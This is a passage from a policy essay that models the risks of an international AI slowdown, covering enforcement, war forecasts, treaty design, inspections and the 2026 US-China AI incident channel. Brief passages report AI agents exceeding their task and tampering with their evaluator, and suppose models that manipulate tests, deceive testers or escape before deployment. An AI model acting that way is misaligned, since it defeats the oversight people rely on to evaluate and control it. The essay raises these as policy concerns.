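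Gan's most surprising result is that overhang can make the transition safer. In one calculation, safety research achieves nothing, but compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start. The company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster than it would have without the pause, so it spends less time with dangerous systems and the chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points. In the terms used above, k would be below 1.

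The result depends on Gan's assumption, which critics of a pause would reject, that the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is, regardless of how fast the company gets there. Gan acknowledges that k could be well above 1 if rushing makes each step more dangerous. Modellers cannot be sure whether an overhang helps or hurts until someone can measure how speed affects risk.

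Slowing development without stopping it can also increase the risk of catastrophe in this model. One proposal sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which leaves less for making AI more capable. If the safety research achieves nothing, the company spends longer with each dangerous system, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Similarly, under the break-even rule, no yearly hazard is worth accepting when r = 0.

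### What the models leave out

Bostrom says that his models treat timing as if the world had a knob for choosing the launch date. Gan's main model similarly assumes that the company follows the rules and that monitoring works. It represents a foreign rival only as a fixed limit on delay. If other people can resist, cheat or change their minds, the planner can't be sure of launching on the chosen date.

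A slowdown may last too long even if everyone agreed when it should end. Bostrom points out that the people in charge when the date arrives may have their own reasons to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. In the formula, the planner launches when the risk falls to the right level, but an official who would be blamed for a disaster may wait longer.

A slowdown agreement may also collapse too soon. Suppose that, in the example with e = 0.4 percent, the agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse leads to an immediate launch with 1.5 times the usual transition risk. The best planned wait is then about 12 years, and the agreement has a 44 percent chance of collapsing before that. The chance of success is 84 percent, compared with 89 percent for an agreement that always lasts. The slowdown still keeps about half of the possible gain over launching at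 once, because even one that collapses after several years allows some safety research.

Governments may also judge the risks differently from a planner who cares about all of humanity. By Binder's rule, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of being conquered or overthrown would launch once the transition risk fell to 9 percent, instead of waiting for it to fall to 1 percent. If the slowdown raised the government's estimate of that yearly chance to 3 percent, it would be above the example's 2.5 percent limit, and the government would want to launch at once. Enforcement can therefore cause the defection it is meant to prevent, well before the danger to humanity is high enough to justify a launch.

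The terms also depend on one another. Stricter inspections could raise or lower e, and restricting research on algorithms would lower k but might raise e and slow safety research. A modeller who changes one term and holds the others fixed may be describing a slowdown that nobody could carry out.

The planner in these formulas chooses a launch date in advance and learns nothing along the way. Bostrom partly corrects this with a model in which the planner runs safety tests and can launch early after good results or wait after bad ones. A similar approach could apply to enforcement. Suppose that e is equally likely to be zero or 0.8 percent a year. A planner who has to fix the date without knowing which would wait about 15 years and succeed 89 percent of the time. A planner who could find out at the start would wait 30 years if e were zero and 9 years if it were 0.8 percent, and would succeed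 90 percent of the time on average. The gain is small here, but it would be larger if some slowdowns turned out to be so dangerous that the planner should abandon them at once.

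## What numbers should go into such a model, and compared with what?

The calculations so far used invented values for the enforcement hazard e, such as 0.4 percent a year. A realistic value depends on what would have happened without a slowdown, because e should not include wars that would have broken out anyway. It also depends on how much worse it is to lose humanity's whole future than to lose a large part of the population.

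### Only the added risk counts

Suppose the chance of a war between the United States and China is 1.5 percent a year in an unrestrained AI race and 2 percent a year under a strictly enforced slowdown. Enforcement then adds 0.5 percentage points a year, and only that increase belongs in e. If the slowdown eased tensions and lowered the chance to 1.2 percent, e would be negative, and the danger of war would be a reason to slow down.

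Yearly figures can mislead, however, because a slowdown lasts longer than the race it replaces. A race that reached superintelligence in three years, at 1.5 percent a year, would carry a total risk of war of about 4 percent. A 15-year slowdown at 1.2 percent a year would carry about 17 percent, even though each year was safer. The slowdown compares this badly only if a successful launch ends the danger of war, as Binder's model assumes. Otherwise, the world that raced would face more years of risk after the launch.

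In Binder's formula, the planner can also launch advanced AI today. If advanced AI is still three years away, the dangers of those years lower the chance of success without a slowdown below the 80 percent used in the earlier example.

The alternative to an enforced treaty could be a pause by the leading country alone rather than a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the chance of losing control of AI, leaving out war. With its illustrative inputs, that chance is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, 29 percent if the leading country pauses alone for a year, and 27 percent if both pause for a year. A one-year treaty therefore lowers the risk by 53 percentage points compared with the race but by only 2 compared with the leader's pause, so even a small risk from enforcement could make the treaty worse than the leader pausing alone.

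Enforcement is much more useful in the second year of a pause, because the leader can pause alone for only about 12 months before the other country overtakes it. A joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7 percent.

Domestic rules are another possible baseline. In a worked example, AI Futures Project supposes that American regulation could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent at full speed to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. An analyst who accepted those figures should credit an international agreement only with any further reduction from about 40 percent.

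### Could enforcement make war less likely?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race could lead to war. Armed forces would hurry to automate, perhaps even handing over decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and leaders would have less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also be quick to strike if it feared, even wrongly, that its rival would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Competition over chips would add to the tension over Taiwan.

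*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of disaster would restrain competitors in an AI race. In a nuclear stand-off, a state that holds back can expect to survive, and the more destructive a war would be, the less either side wants to strike first. In the paper's model, holding back does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the rival may cause it anyway, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy.

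If these arguments are right, a slowdown that both countries kept to would remove much of the reason to fight, and e could be negative. It would also reduce the chance that the winner of a race dominates everyone else.

The best argument for a positive e starts from a doubt that Rendall and colleagues raise themselves. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. But governments would probably not accept a strict ban until they believed superintelligence was a mortal danger, so winning support for the ban could destroy the complacency that now helps keep the peace. The ban would then have to last for years, and it would give frightened governments a list of forbidden activities to look for.

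A treaty might not spread power more widely either. In a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts, 43 percent expected a binding international treaty to concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*).

The sign of e depends mostly on how frightened governments would be without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that analysts differ widely on how likely preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low one. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks should expect a workable agreement to prevent more wars than it causes, but if Burdette is right, there are few such wars to prevent, and a war over inspections would nearly always be an extra one.

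The value of e also depends on the terms of the slowdown. It is probably close to zero, and may well be negative, for a short pause that both great powers want, but it is very likely positive for a long ban that a coalition tries to impose on an unwilling nuclear power.

### Deaths and lost futures

The two models in the previous section need different numbers for the same catastrophe, since Bostrom's counts the remaining years of life of people alive today and Binder's counts only whether humanity reaches a good future. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild. A permanent world tyranny might kill far fewer people and still end humanity's chance of a good future.

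Suppose that enforcing a slowdown adds a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills 20 percent of people. The average person's chance of dying in it is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 a year, which raises Bostrom's yearly death rate from 0.025 to 0.027. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 0.10 a year, his formula gives:

- without the war: 10 × ln(0.20 × 0.125/0.02429) ≈ 0.29 years, or about three and a half months
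- with the war: 10 × ln(0.20 × 0.127/0.02629), which is below zero, so the best choice is to launch at once

This change matters little, because even without the war, waiting three and a half months would have added only about seven weeks to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The best delay in the previous section was eight months only because research there reduced the risk slightly faster, at a rate of 0.105. If the transition risk is 50 percent, the same war shortens the best delay only from 9.5 years to 8.8.

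Binder's model also requires an estimate of the fraction of such wars from which humanity would never recover. If that fraction is one in fifty, the war adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the yearly existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently losing humanity's prospects. This raises the total background risk from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year, shortens the best wait from 30 years to about 28, and lowers the chance of success by about half a percentage point.

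During those 28 years, though, the chance of a war that killed 1.6 billion people would be about one in four. A planner who cared only about humanity's long-term prospects would accept that risk in return for safer AI.

Other moral views give results in between. All the rows below use a transition risk of 20 percent, a rate of 0.10 and the same war:

| What the planner cares about | Best wait without the war | Best wait with the war |
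|---|---|---|
| People alive today, counting every year of life equally | 3.5 months | None |
| People alive today, counting each future year 3 percent less than the one before | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| A young person with 60 years left to live | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Humanity's long-term prospects | 30 years | 28 years |

The first planner wants an early launch because 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay. Discounting future years makes the planner more willing to wait, because much of the benefit of a launch comes from very long lives, and most of those years are far away. Young people can wait longer because they are less likely to die in the meantime. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours less delay.

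The last planner can wait for decades because ordinary deaths do not reduce the chance that humanity reaches a good future. For the same reason, this planner almost ignores a war from which humanity would recover. Few people hold either view in such a pure form. Most would probably see 1.6 billion deaths as a reason in itself to oppose a policy, especially if the policy had caused them.

Permanent world tyranny, unlike war, counts for more in Binder's model than in Bostrom's. A 0.02 percent yearly chance of it shortens Binder's best wait exactly as much as the 1 percent chance of war. In Bostrom's basic formula, tyranny has no effect unless the regime kills people. His version with quality-of-life weights could count some of the misery, but not the loss to later generations.

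An analyst who gives a war less weight because it leaves survivors has to do the same for an AI takeover. Bostrom says the transition risk in his formula can represent the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, a 20 percent chance of one then counts as a 10 percent risk, and launching immediately is best even without a war. In Binder's model, the same chance still counts as 20 percent if humans never regain control.

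### What forecasters have estimated

Most of the published forecasts that could serve as inputs concern war between the United States and China. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) asked *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* The forecast was much lower in late 2024 than a year later. A broader Metaculus question, on whether fighting between the two countries would kill at least 100 people by mid-century, produced a much higher figure. The site's forecasters have also considered an attack on Taiwan, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus*. The other figures in the table are individual judgements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites Toby Ord's estimate for nuclear war, and the estimate for totalitarianism is Bryan Caplan's.

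| Event | Estimate | Date and method |
|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 9% (range 5–20%) | Late 2024; 433 forecasters |
| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | November 2025; 575 forecasters |
| US–China war before 2050 | 15% | November 2025; 60 forecasters |
| US–China fighting that kills at least 100 people before 2050 | 44.5% (range 25–53%) | About January 2025; 79 forecasters |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan before 2035 | 1.5% | November 2025; 28 forecasters |
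| Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan during 2026 | 10% | 2026; Metaculus forecasters |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war, per century | 0.1% | 2020; Ord's judgement |
| Totalitarian world government within 1,000 years that lasts another 1,000 | 5% | 2008; Caplan's judgement |

These figures cover different periods, so an analyst has to convert them to yearly rates. A 15 percent chance of war over about nine years is 1.8 percent a year, roughly twice the rate implied by the forecast from late 2024. The 44.5 percent figure is about 2.4 percent a year, which makes it much less of an outlier. That figure would include a single naval clash that killed 100 sailors.

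Forecasts from small groups deserve less trust. For example, in November 2025 the estimates for war before 2035 and before 2050 were both 15 percent, which would make sense only if there were no risk of war between 2035 and 2050.

The worked example looks very pessimistic next to these forecasts. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would almost certainly be nuclear, and a 1.5 percent risk from all causes over nine years is only about 0.17 percent a year. If enforcement doubled that risk, and every such conflict killed a fifth of humanity, Bostrom's best delay would fall from three and a half months to about two, and Binder's 30-year wait would shorten by about four months.

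One in fifty may also be too high an estimate of the share of wars that humanity never recovers from. At 0.17 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear conflict over a century would be about 15 percent. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent a century, which suggests that fewer than one such conflict in 150 would be irreversible. This ratio is rough because the two estimates come from different people and are based on different definitions of nuclear war. The share could also be higher among the largest wars, since most nuclear conflicts would probably kill far less than a fifth of humanity.

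There is much less evidence on conflict over AI. Brandt and Segal surveyed experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses, mostly from North America. The experts thought the dangers of putting AI into military systems, such as rushed decisions and loss of control, made war between great powers more likely, but they did not estimate how likely. Yan (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, expects a lower risk of direct war over the next decade but a growing contest over AI. Yan, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rated an earlier set of his own predictions 82.3 percent accurate.

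Delaney's guesses about mutual sabotage implied a 17 percent chance that China would seriously delay American AI and the United States would refuse to back down. That estimate is for a race without a treaty, so it belongs in the baseline rather than in e.

No published estimate appears to isolate the part of these risks that enforcing an AI slowdown would cause. The war forecasts cover war from any cause, including a conflict over Taiwan or an accident at sea. Caplan's figure works out to about 0.005 percent a year and dates from long before anyone proposed policing AI chips. Any value of e used today is therefore a judgement, even if the formula it goes into is precise.

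Forecasters could help by making one estimate for a world with a slowdown and another for a world without one. In *US-China war before 2035?*, will_aldred used this approach with a condition about an American sea-launched cruise missile. Six forecasters put the chance of war at 10 percent if the condition was met and 4 percent if it was not.

The difference would not show that the missile caused the extra risk, because the United States might be more likely to build it when relations with China were already bad. An AI treaty could look safer than it was, since governments on good terms are more likely to sign one. Forecasters would need to imagine two worlds, one with the treaty and one without, in which relations were equally good up to the day of signing.

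Testing such forecasts would be harder still. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) cites a warning from Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to test the accuracy of probability judgements below 1 percent. Nearly every plausible value of e falls below that. A forecaster who said 0.02 percent a year and one who said 0.4 percent would both expect no catastrophe for decades, yet their figures could imply waits that differ by more than ten years.

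### Errors of accounting

The forecast of a US–China war already includes wars over chips and AI, so an analyst who uses it for background risk and then adds a separate figure for wars over AI counts some wars twice. Double counting can also happen when one disaster leads to another. If a war over inspections drives a government to launch unsafe AI, and the AI then kills everyone, the extinction should count as a failed launch and not also as an existential war. The simplest rule for Binder's model is to assign each loss to the event that makes it irreversible.

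An analyst can also count benefits twice. The fall from 75 to 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example is a reduction in transition risk, so one who has already included it in that term cannot also use it to argue that e is negative.

Using a single value of e for every kind of slowdown is also a mistake, because the risk depends on how strict the slowdown is and how long it lasts. Suppose light inspections bring a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe through war and a 0.6 percent chance through hidden projects, while strict inspections bring 0.5 and 0.1 percent. The totals are then 0.7 percent for light inspections and 0.6 percent for strict ones. An analyst who combined the war risk of light inspections with the hidden-project risk of strict ones would get 0.2 percent, which neither kind of inspection can achieve.

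The length of a pause matters because the time available to respond to a violation shrinks as the pause continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that secretly resumed work at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that resumed after two years would need less than six. A value of e estimated for the first year would therefore be too low for the third. The risk could instead fall over time if inspectors gained experience and governments got used to settling disputes, but an analyst should justify that assumption.

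Perhaps the most common error is to assume ideal conditions for the pause but realistic ones for the race, or the reverse. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a 7 percent risk after an ideal two-year joint pause, in which both countries comply and the first to finish makes the whole world safe. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent, almost as high as in the race.

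The model also shows that a domestic rule can look safer than it is when an analyst ignores foreign rivals. One limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent if the other country keeps racing. Scher and colleagues compare a pause with "the current race", which is a fair baseline only if their pause is equally realistic. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

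Both versions of this error appeared in a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted it, and Scott Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants used "pause" to mean different policies. Some meant a short stop just before AI became dangerous, others a halt until a regulator was ready, and others a ban lasting decades. Nobody defended the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter earlier that year.

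Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, described one that many countries refused to join. In that scenario, illegal laboratories would appear, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries outside the pause, perhaps working remotely, and pausing countries might go to war to stop the others. These dangers were realistic, but Belrose compared them with continued development in which efforts to make AI safe were going fairly well. People who expected the race to develop AI to end in disaster were comparing the pause with something much worse.

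Supporters of the short stop made the opposite mistake if they assumed it would be well timed. Ideally, a country two years ahead of China would stop just before its AI became dangerous and resume just before China caught up. Alexander pointed out that there might be no way to know how close the danger was or how long the lead would last.

David Manheim, who supported regulation, wrote afterwards that many opponents were against something different from what supporters had in mind. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about what would happen, not about values.

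Alexander estimated that AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, and that a world without advanced AI had a more than 50 percent chance of being dead or in severe decline within a century. Fifty percent a century is about 0.7 percent a year. In Binder's model, with safety research still reducing the transition risk at a rate of 0.10, these figures give a best wait of about 11 years instead of 30. But his second estimate included impoverishment and failing institutions, from which a civilisation might recover, so a planner concerned only with permanent losses should use a lower background risk and wait longer.

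## How could a slowdown be designed to reduce these risks?

The governments that negotiate a slowdown choose its terms, but they can't minimise every danger at once. For example, an expiry date protects people from permanent surveillance, but every developer then knows when the race will start again.

### Length, timing, membership and scope

A short pause leaves less time for false alarms and builds up a smaller overhang. It also ends before algorithms improve enough that inspectors need to look for small clusters. But a few months may not make advanced AI much safer. Governments might then keep extending the pause, and run a long slowdown with inspectors and dispute rules meant for a short one.

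Starting a slowdown early gives governments time to train inspectors and test their equipment before a mistake could be fatal. Teams developing AI in secret would also have weaker AI systems to help them. Scher and colleagues add that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will have spread, more firms will be able to make them, and AI will be speeding up its own development. But an early slowdown has to last longer to cover the dangerous period, which gives surveillance powers more time to grow.

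Governments could also agree on a trigger instead of a date. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree on warning signs in advance, and slow or pause specified work when the signs appear. These might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or unusual growth in a developer's use of chips, though that growth could easily have an innocent cause. Neither country would have to give anything up when it signed, but they would argue later over whether the threshold had been reached. The country in the lead would have a strong reason to deny it, and most of the evidence would be inside its own companies.

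A country that pauses alone needs no foreign inspectors, and nobody can accuse it of breaking a treaty. But its rivals catch up, so the pause has to be short. A mutual pause can last longer, but each side may suspect the other of breaking its promises. A middle option is for each government to announce its own limit and keep it for as long as the other does. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons this way, without a treaty. The process was very fast, but neither country could check the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

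Governments also have to decide whether to limit chip production or only training. If they limit only training, people can keep using existing AI, but a country that breaks the agreement already has the chips it needs. Cutting production slows breakout, especially as old chips wear out. It does less to prevent a jump in capability, because most of an overhang comes from algorithms. China, which is still building its chip industry, would probably see a production freeze as a plan to keep it behind. A milder rule would let factories keep working but require all new AI chips to go to sites that inspectors can already enter.

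### More time before anyone attacks

In the earlier example of a 90-day breakout, rivals took 60 days to notice and had only 20 left for diplomacy. Inspectors living at the largest sites might notice within 20 days, leaving 60 for diplomacy. The agreement could also make owners remove the high-speed cables that join thousands of chips into one machine. If reinstalling the cables took a month, there would be 90 days for diplomacy. Most of the chips could still serve customers without them.

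The extra time is useful only if governments have agreed what to do with it. They could adopt a sequence like this:

| Evidence so far | What the accuser may do |
|---|---|
| One unexplained reading | Ask for an explanation in private |
| No convincing explanation | Test again with a method that fails for different reasons |
| Both tests indicate cheating | Send inspectors, including some from other countries |
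| Inspectors find a violation, or the state refuses to admit them | Restart some of its own suspended work |
| The violation continues | Impose sanctions |

Restarting some work gives a frightened government an alternative to attacking. But the accused state may restart work too, and the agreement could collapse in a few weeks. MIRI's draft has a comparable procedure but allows states to skip it in an emergency. Removing that exception would prevent some mistaken attacks, but it would also protect a cheating state that was nearly finished.

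An AI agreement could let a majority of experts decide what the evidence shows, and still require the United States and China to agree on any punishment. Under MIRI's draft, either country could block a finding against itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, five of a commission's eight members could order it to let them in, so Iran, Russia and China could not block the order together. The process took at most 24 days, which critics said was long enough to clean up a small site. An AI developer can delete files in minutes, though it can't hide a hundred thousand chips that quickly.

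Data centres could also be built away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, have suggested, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Separating AI training from the computers that run banks, hospitals and armed forces would have a similar benefit, and would make a government less likely to mistake a limited strike for the start of a general war. But an attack that does less harm is also more tempting. In the earlier example of two rivals, halving the harm from a missile strike would make it worthwhile once the other side's chance of dominance exceeded 20 percent, instead of 40. Remote sites therefore make sense mainly alongside measures that make attacks less likely, such as better information.

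Hotlines are the cheapest safeguard, but they often fail for mundane reasons. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours.

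### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they may have had a recent near miss in mind. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an account of the talks, retells a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. An analyst's chatbot had produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

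China's commerce ministry said China and the US held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the incident channel and another exchange on AI by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

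In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. This may prevent a crisis that neither wants. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. They also include no verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. They are safe to adopt because they set no limits that a country could violate, but this also means they cannot slow AI development.

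On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would meet in Shenzhen, where the US and China would share methods for testing models and create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks.

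The most specific result was an agreement between the two leaders, as reported by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The outcome of the separate AI dialogue is much less clear. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for November. By early December, there was no public report that the dialogue had taken place or that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

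The governments also haven't settled the hardest details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for the two sides to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Huxiu reported that the two governments disagreed about who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security.

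Even a working channel would help with only some of the dangers of a slowdown. Wagman recalls that AI agents at OpenAI went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If American agents got loose in a Chinese network, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel could also carry the private query in the table above, but the governments have set it up for incidents, not suspicions of cheating. Abiri objects that incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

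The channel may also be fragile. The first dialogue took place within the trade talks, so a dispute over chips or rare earths could interrupt further dialogue. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A modest first step would be for the people who would use the line to test it regularly.

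### Limits on the inspectors

A slowdown is less likely to lead to tyranny if the law gives inspectors power over large computing sites and little else. The law could require a judge's approval for any search outside a declared site, and forbid police and tax officials to use what inspectors find. But governments can suspend such rules in an emergency. American law stops officials from using census answers against the people who gave them, but Congress lifted that protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington, D.C. It is therefore safer not to collect information that could be misused. For example, inspectors could measure a computing site's power use, which records nothing about its customers, instead of copying files that could be misused decades later.

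Expiry dates make officials justify their powers again, although Congress repeatedly renewed the provision that allowed bulk collection of phone records. They work better if renewal requires a public report and a new vote, and if the agency's budget expires along with its authority. The limit on training should end gradually so that its expiry doesn't set off a race, and inspectors should stay until the limit has been fully lifted.

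Shared control can prevent one government from using the inspectors for its own purposes. Since the early 1990s, Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentina's nuclear sites while Argentine inspectors have checked Brazil's. An AI agreement could require inspection records to be encrypted so that opening them takes a key from each country. But a government that broke the agreement could then keep the records closed by withholding its key. To address this, the agreement could require unanimity to expand the inspectors' powers but only a majority for findings of fact.

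The privacy of an inspection depends on technology, and much of the necessary technology is unfinished:

| Task | Possible now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and sales records | Finding small or carefully hidden ones |
| Checking that chips are switched off | Seals, cameras, power meters and visits | Nothing essential |
| Telling training from serving customers | Inspectors who can read the operator's code | Sensors that a determined cheat can't fool |
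| Checking declared work without seeing it | Signed reports from the chips, if the operator is honest | Secure computers that both sides trust |
| Tracking individual chips | Serial numbers and optional location software | Tracking that the owner can't disable |

The signed reports come from a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a customer confirm what software the chips are running. The feature was designed mainly to protect customers from outsiders. Researchers have broken similar protections by tampering with the machine itself, and the operator of a suspicious data centre has plenty of time to do the same.

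Nuclear inspectors have tried to solve the same problem. From 1996 to 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, to avoid revealing the design of the weapon parts inside. They built prototypes, but no treaty has used them. Private checks on AI chips could take just as long to win both governments' trust. For now, the least intrusive check that works well is confirming that a machine is off.

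### Raising the limit

Raising limits in steps can prevent a jump only if the limits rise fast enough. Suppose the limit on effective compute doubles every six months after a five-year pause, a fourfold rise each year. At the rates used earlier, better chips and algorithms make a fixed budget go about 4.5 times further each year, so the overhang would keep growing despite the rising limit. Doubling the limit every four months would allow an eightfold rise each year and use up the overhang in about 13 years. If governments also kept better chips off the market during that time, using up the overhang would take a little under eight years. Restraining chip supply may therefore be more useful after a pause than during one.

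The authority could also require safety evidence before each increase in the limit. Outside evaluators would check whether the most capable models allowed so far deceived their testers and whether a spy could steal them. If the models failed, the limit would stay where it was until developers had fixed the problem. This would restore some of the intermediate warnings that a sudden jump removes.

It is hard to decide when to raise the limit on AI development if the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. If the limit rises only when somebody proves that the next model is safe, it may never rise. In a mutual agreement, a country that was behind could also reject good evidence to hold back the leader. If the limit rises unless somebody proves danger, it may rise because evaluators missed the problem that the slowdown was meant to find. A reasonable compromise would be to allow small steps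 automatically unless a model fails a test chosen in advance, and to require strong evidence of safety before a large one, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

### MIRI's stages or Bostrom's late pause?

MIRI would halt AI development soon, before AI systems can automate AI research, and keep it halted for as long as safety requires. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the full agreement at once, so they propose building up to it in stages.

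Introducing a slowdown in stages would let each country see whether the other keeps small promises before either makes large ones. If countries began by reporting their chips, for example, they would risk little, and inspectors could learn which readings were harmless before any counted as evidence of cheating. But a government that knows what the last stage will demand can use the early stages to hide chips. A slow start also uses up time, and Scher and colleagues think there may be little of it.

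Bostrom recommends that developers move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, which count only the effects on people alive today, short delays are usually best.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people could safely stop so close to superintelligence. If they could, Bostrom's plan would let researchers study the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor, and the enforcement powers would exist only briefly. But a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or escape before anyone deployed it, in which case the pause would come too late. Rivals would also be only months from a decisive advantage, so cheating would be most attractive then. MIRI's plan avoids this situation but requires years of inspections and restrictions on research.

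Governments could build an inspection system before they need to enforce a pause. They might register large clusters and install power meters now, without limiting training, and suspend the largest runs only when agreed warning signs appeared. This would make a late pause much easier to verify. It would also give governments a list of one another's most valuable targets, and monitoring equipment that a later leader could use for other purposes.

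### A six-month suspension

These choices can be combined in Bostrom's lightest kind of international pause, a fixed suspension of large training runs. Suppose the United States and China have about equally advanced projects and suspend every run above 10^26 FLOP for six months. They switch off their 20 largest training centres and let resident inspectors from the other side check that they stay off. Smaller centres keep serving customers and running experiments.

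The agreement makes war less likely because it places no demands on other countries and doesn't authorise force. If one side cheats, the other resumes training. Neither government would have much reason to issue an ultimatum, because waiting a few months would end the dispute anyway. One government might still attack if it thought the other was about to finish a superintelligence in secret.

If each centre has a 1 percent chance of producing a false alarm during the six months, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm overall. In the earlier example, 1,000 centres with the same error rate produced about ten false alarms a year. A centre that should be off also has few innocent reasons to draw 100 megawatts, and an inspector can visit the same day.

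This is a strong reason to keep the centres idle, but that would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a centre with 100,000 chips would forgo nearly $900 million in six months, and 20 of them about $18 billion. Companies would ask to use the chips to serve customers. If governments agreed, inspectors would have to tell training from inference, which they can't yet do reliably without looking at the operator's code.

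A new export rule, such as the one on rented chips that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen summit, could end the suspension. To prevent this, both governments could promise not to add export controls on chips or rare earths for six months. Washington would give up some bargaining power, and China might use the time to stockpile chips.

The suspension's short duration reduces the danger of surveillance more than any other danger. The governments need legal power over 20 buildings and the companies that own them, and this power can lapse when the suspension ends. They don't have to search homes, interview researchers or monitor internet traffic.

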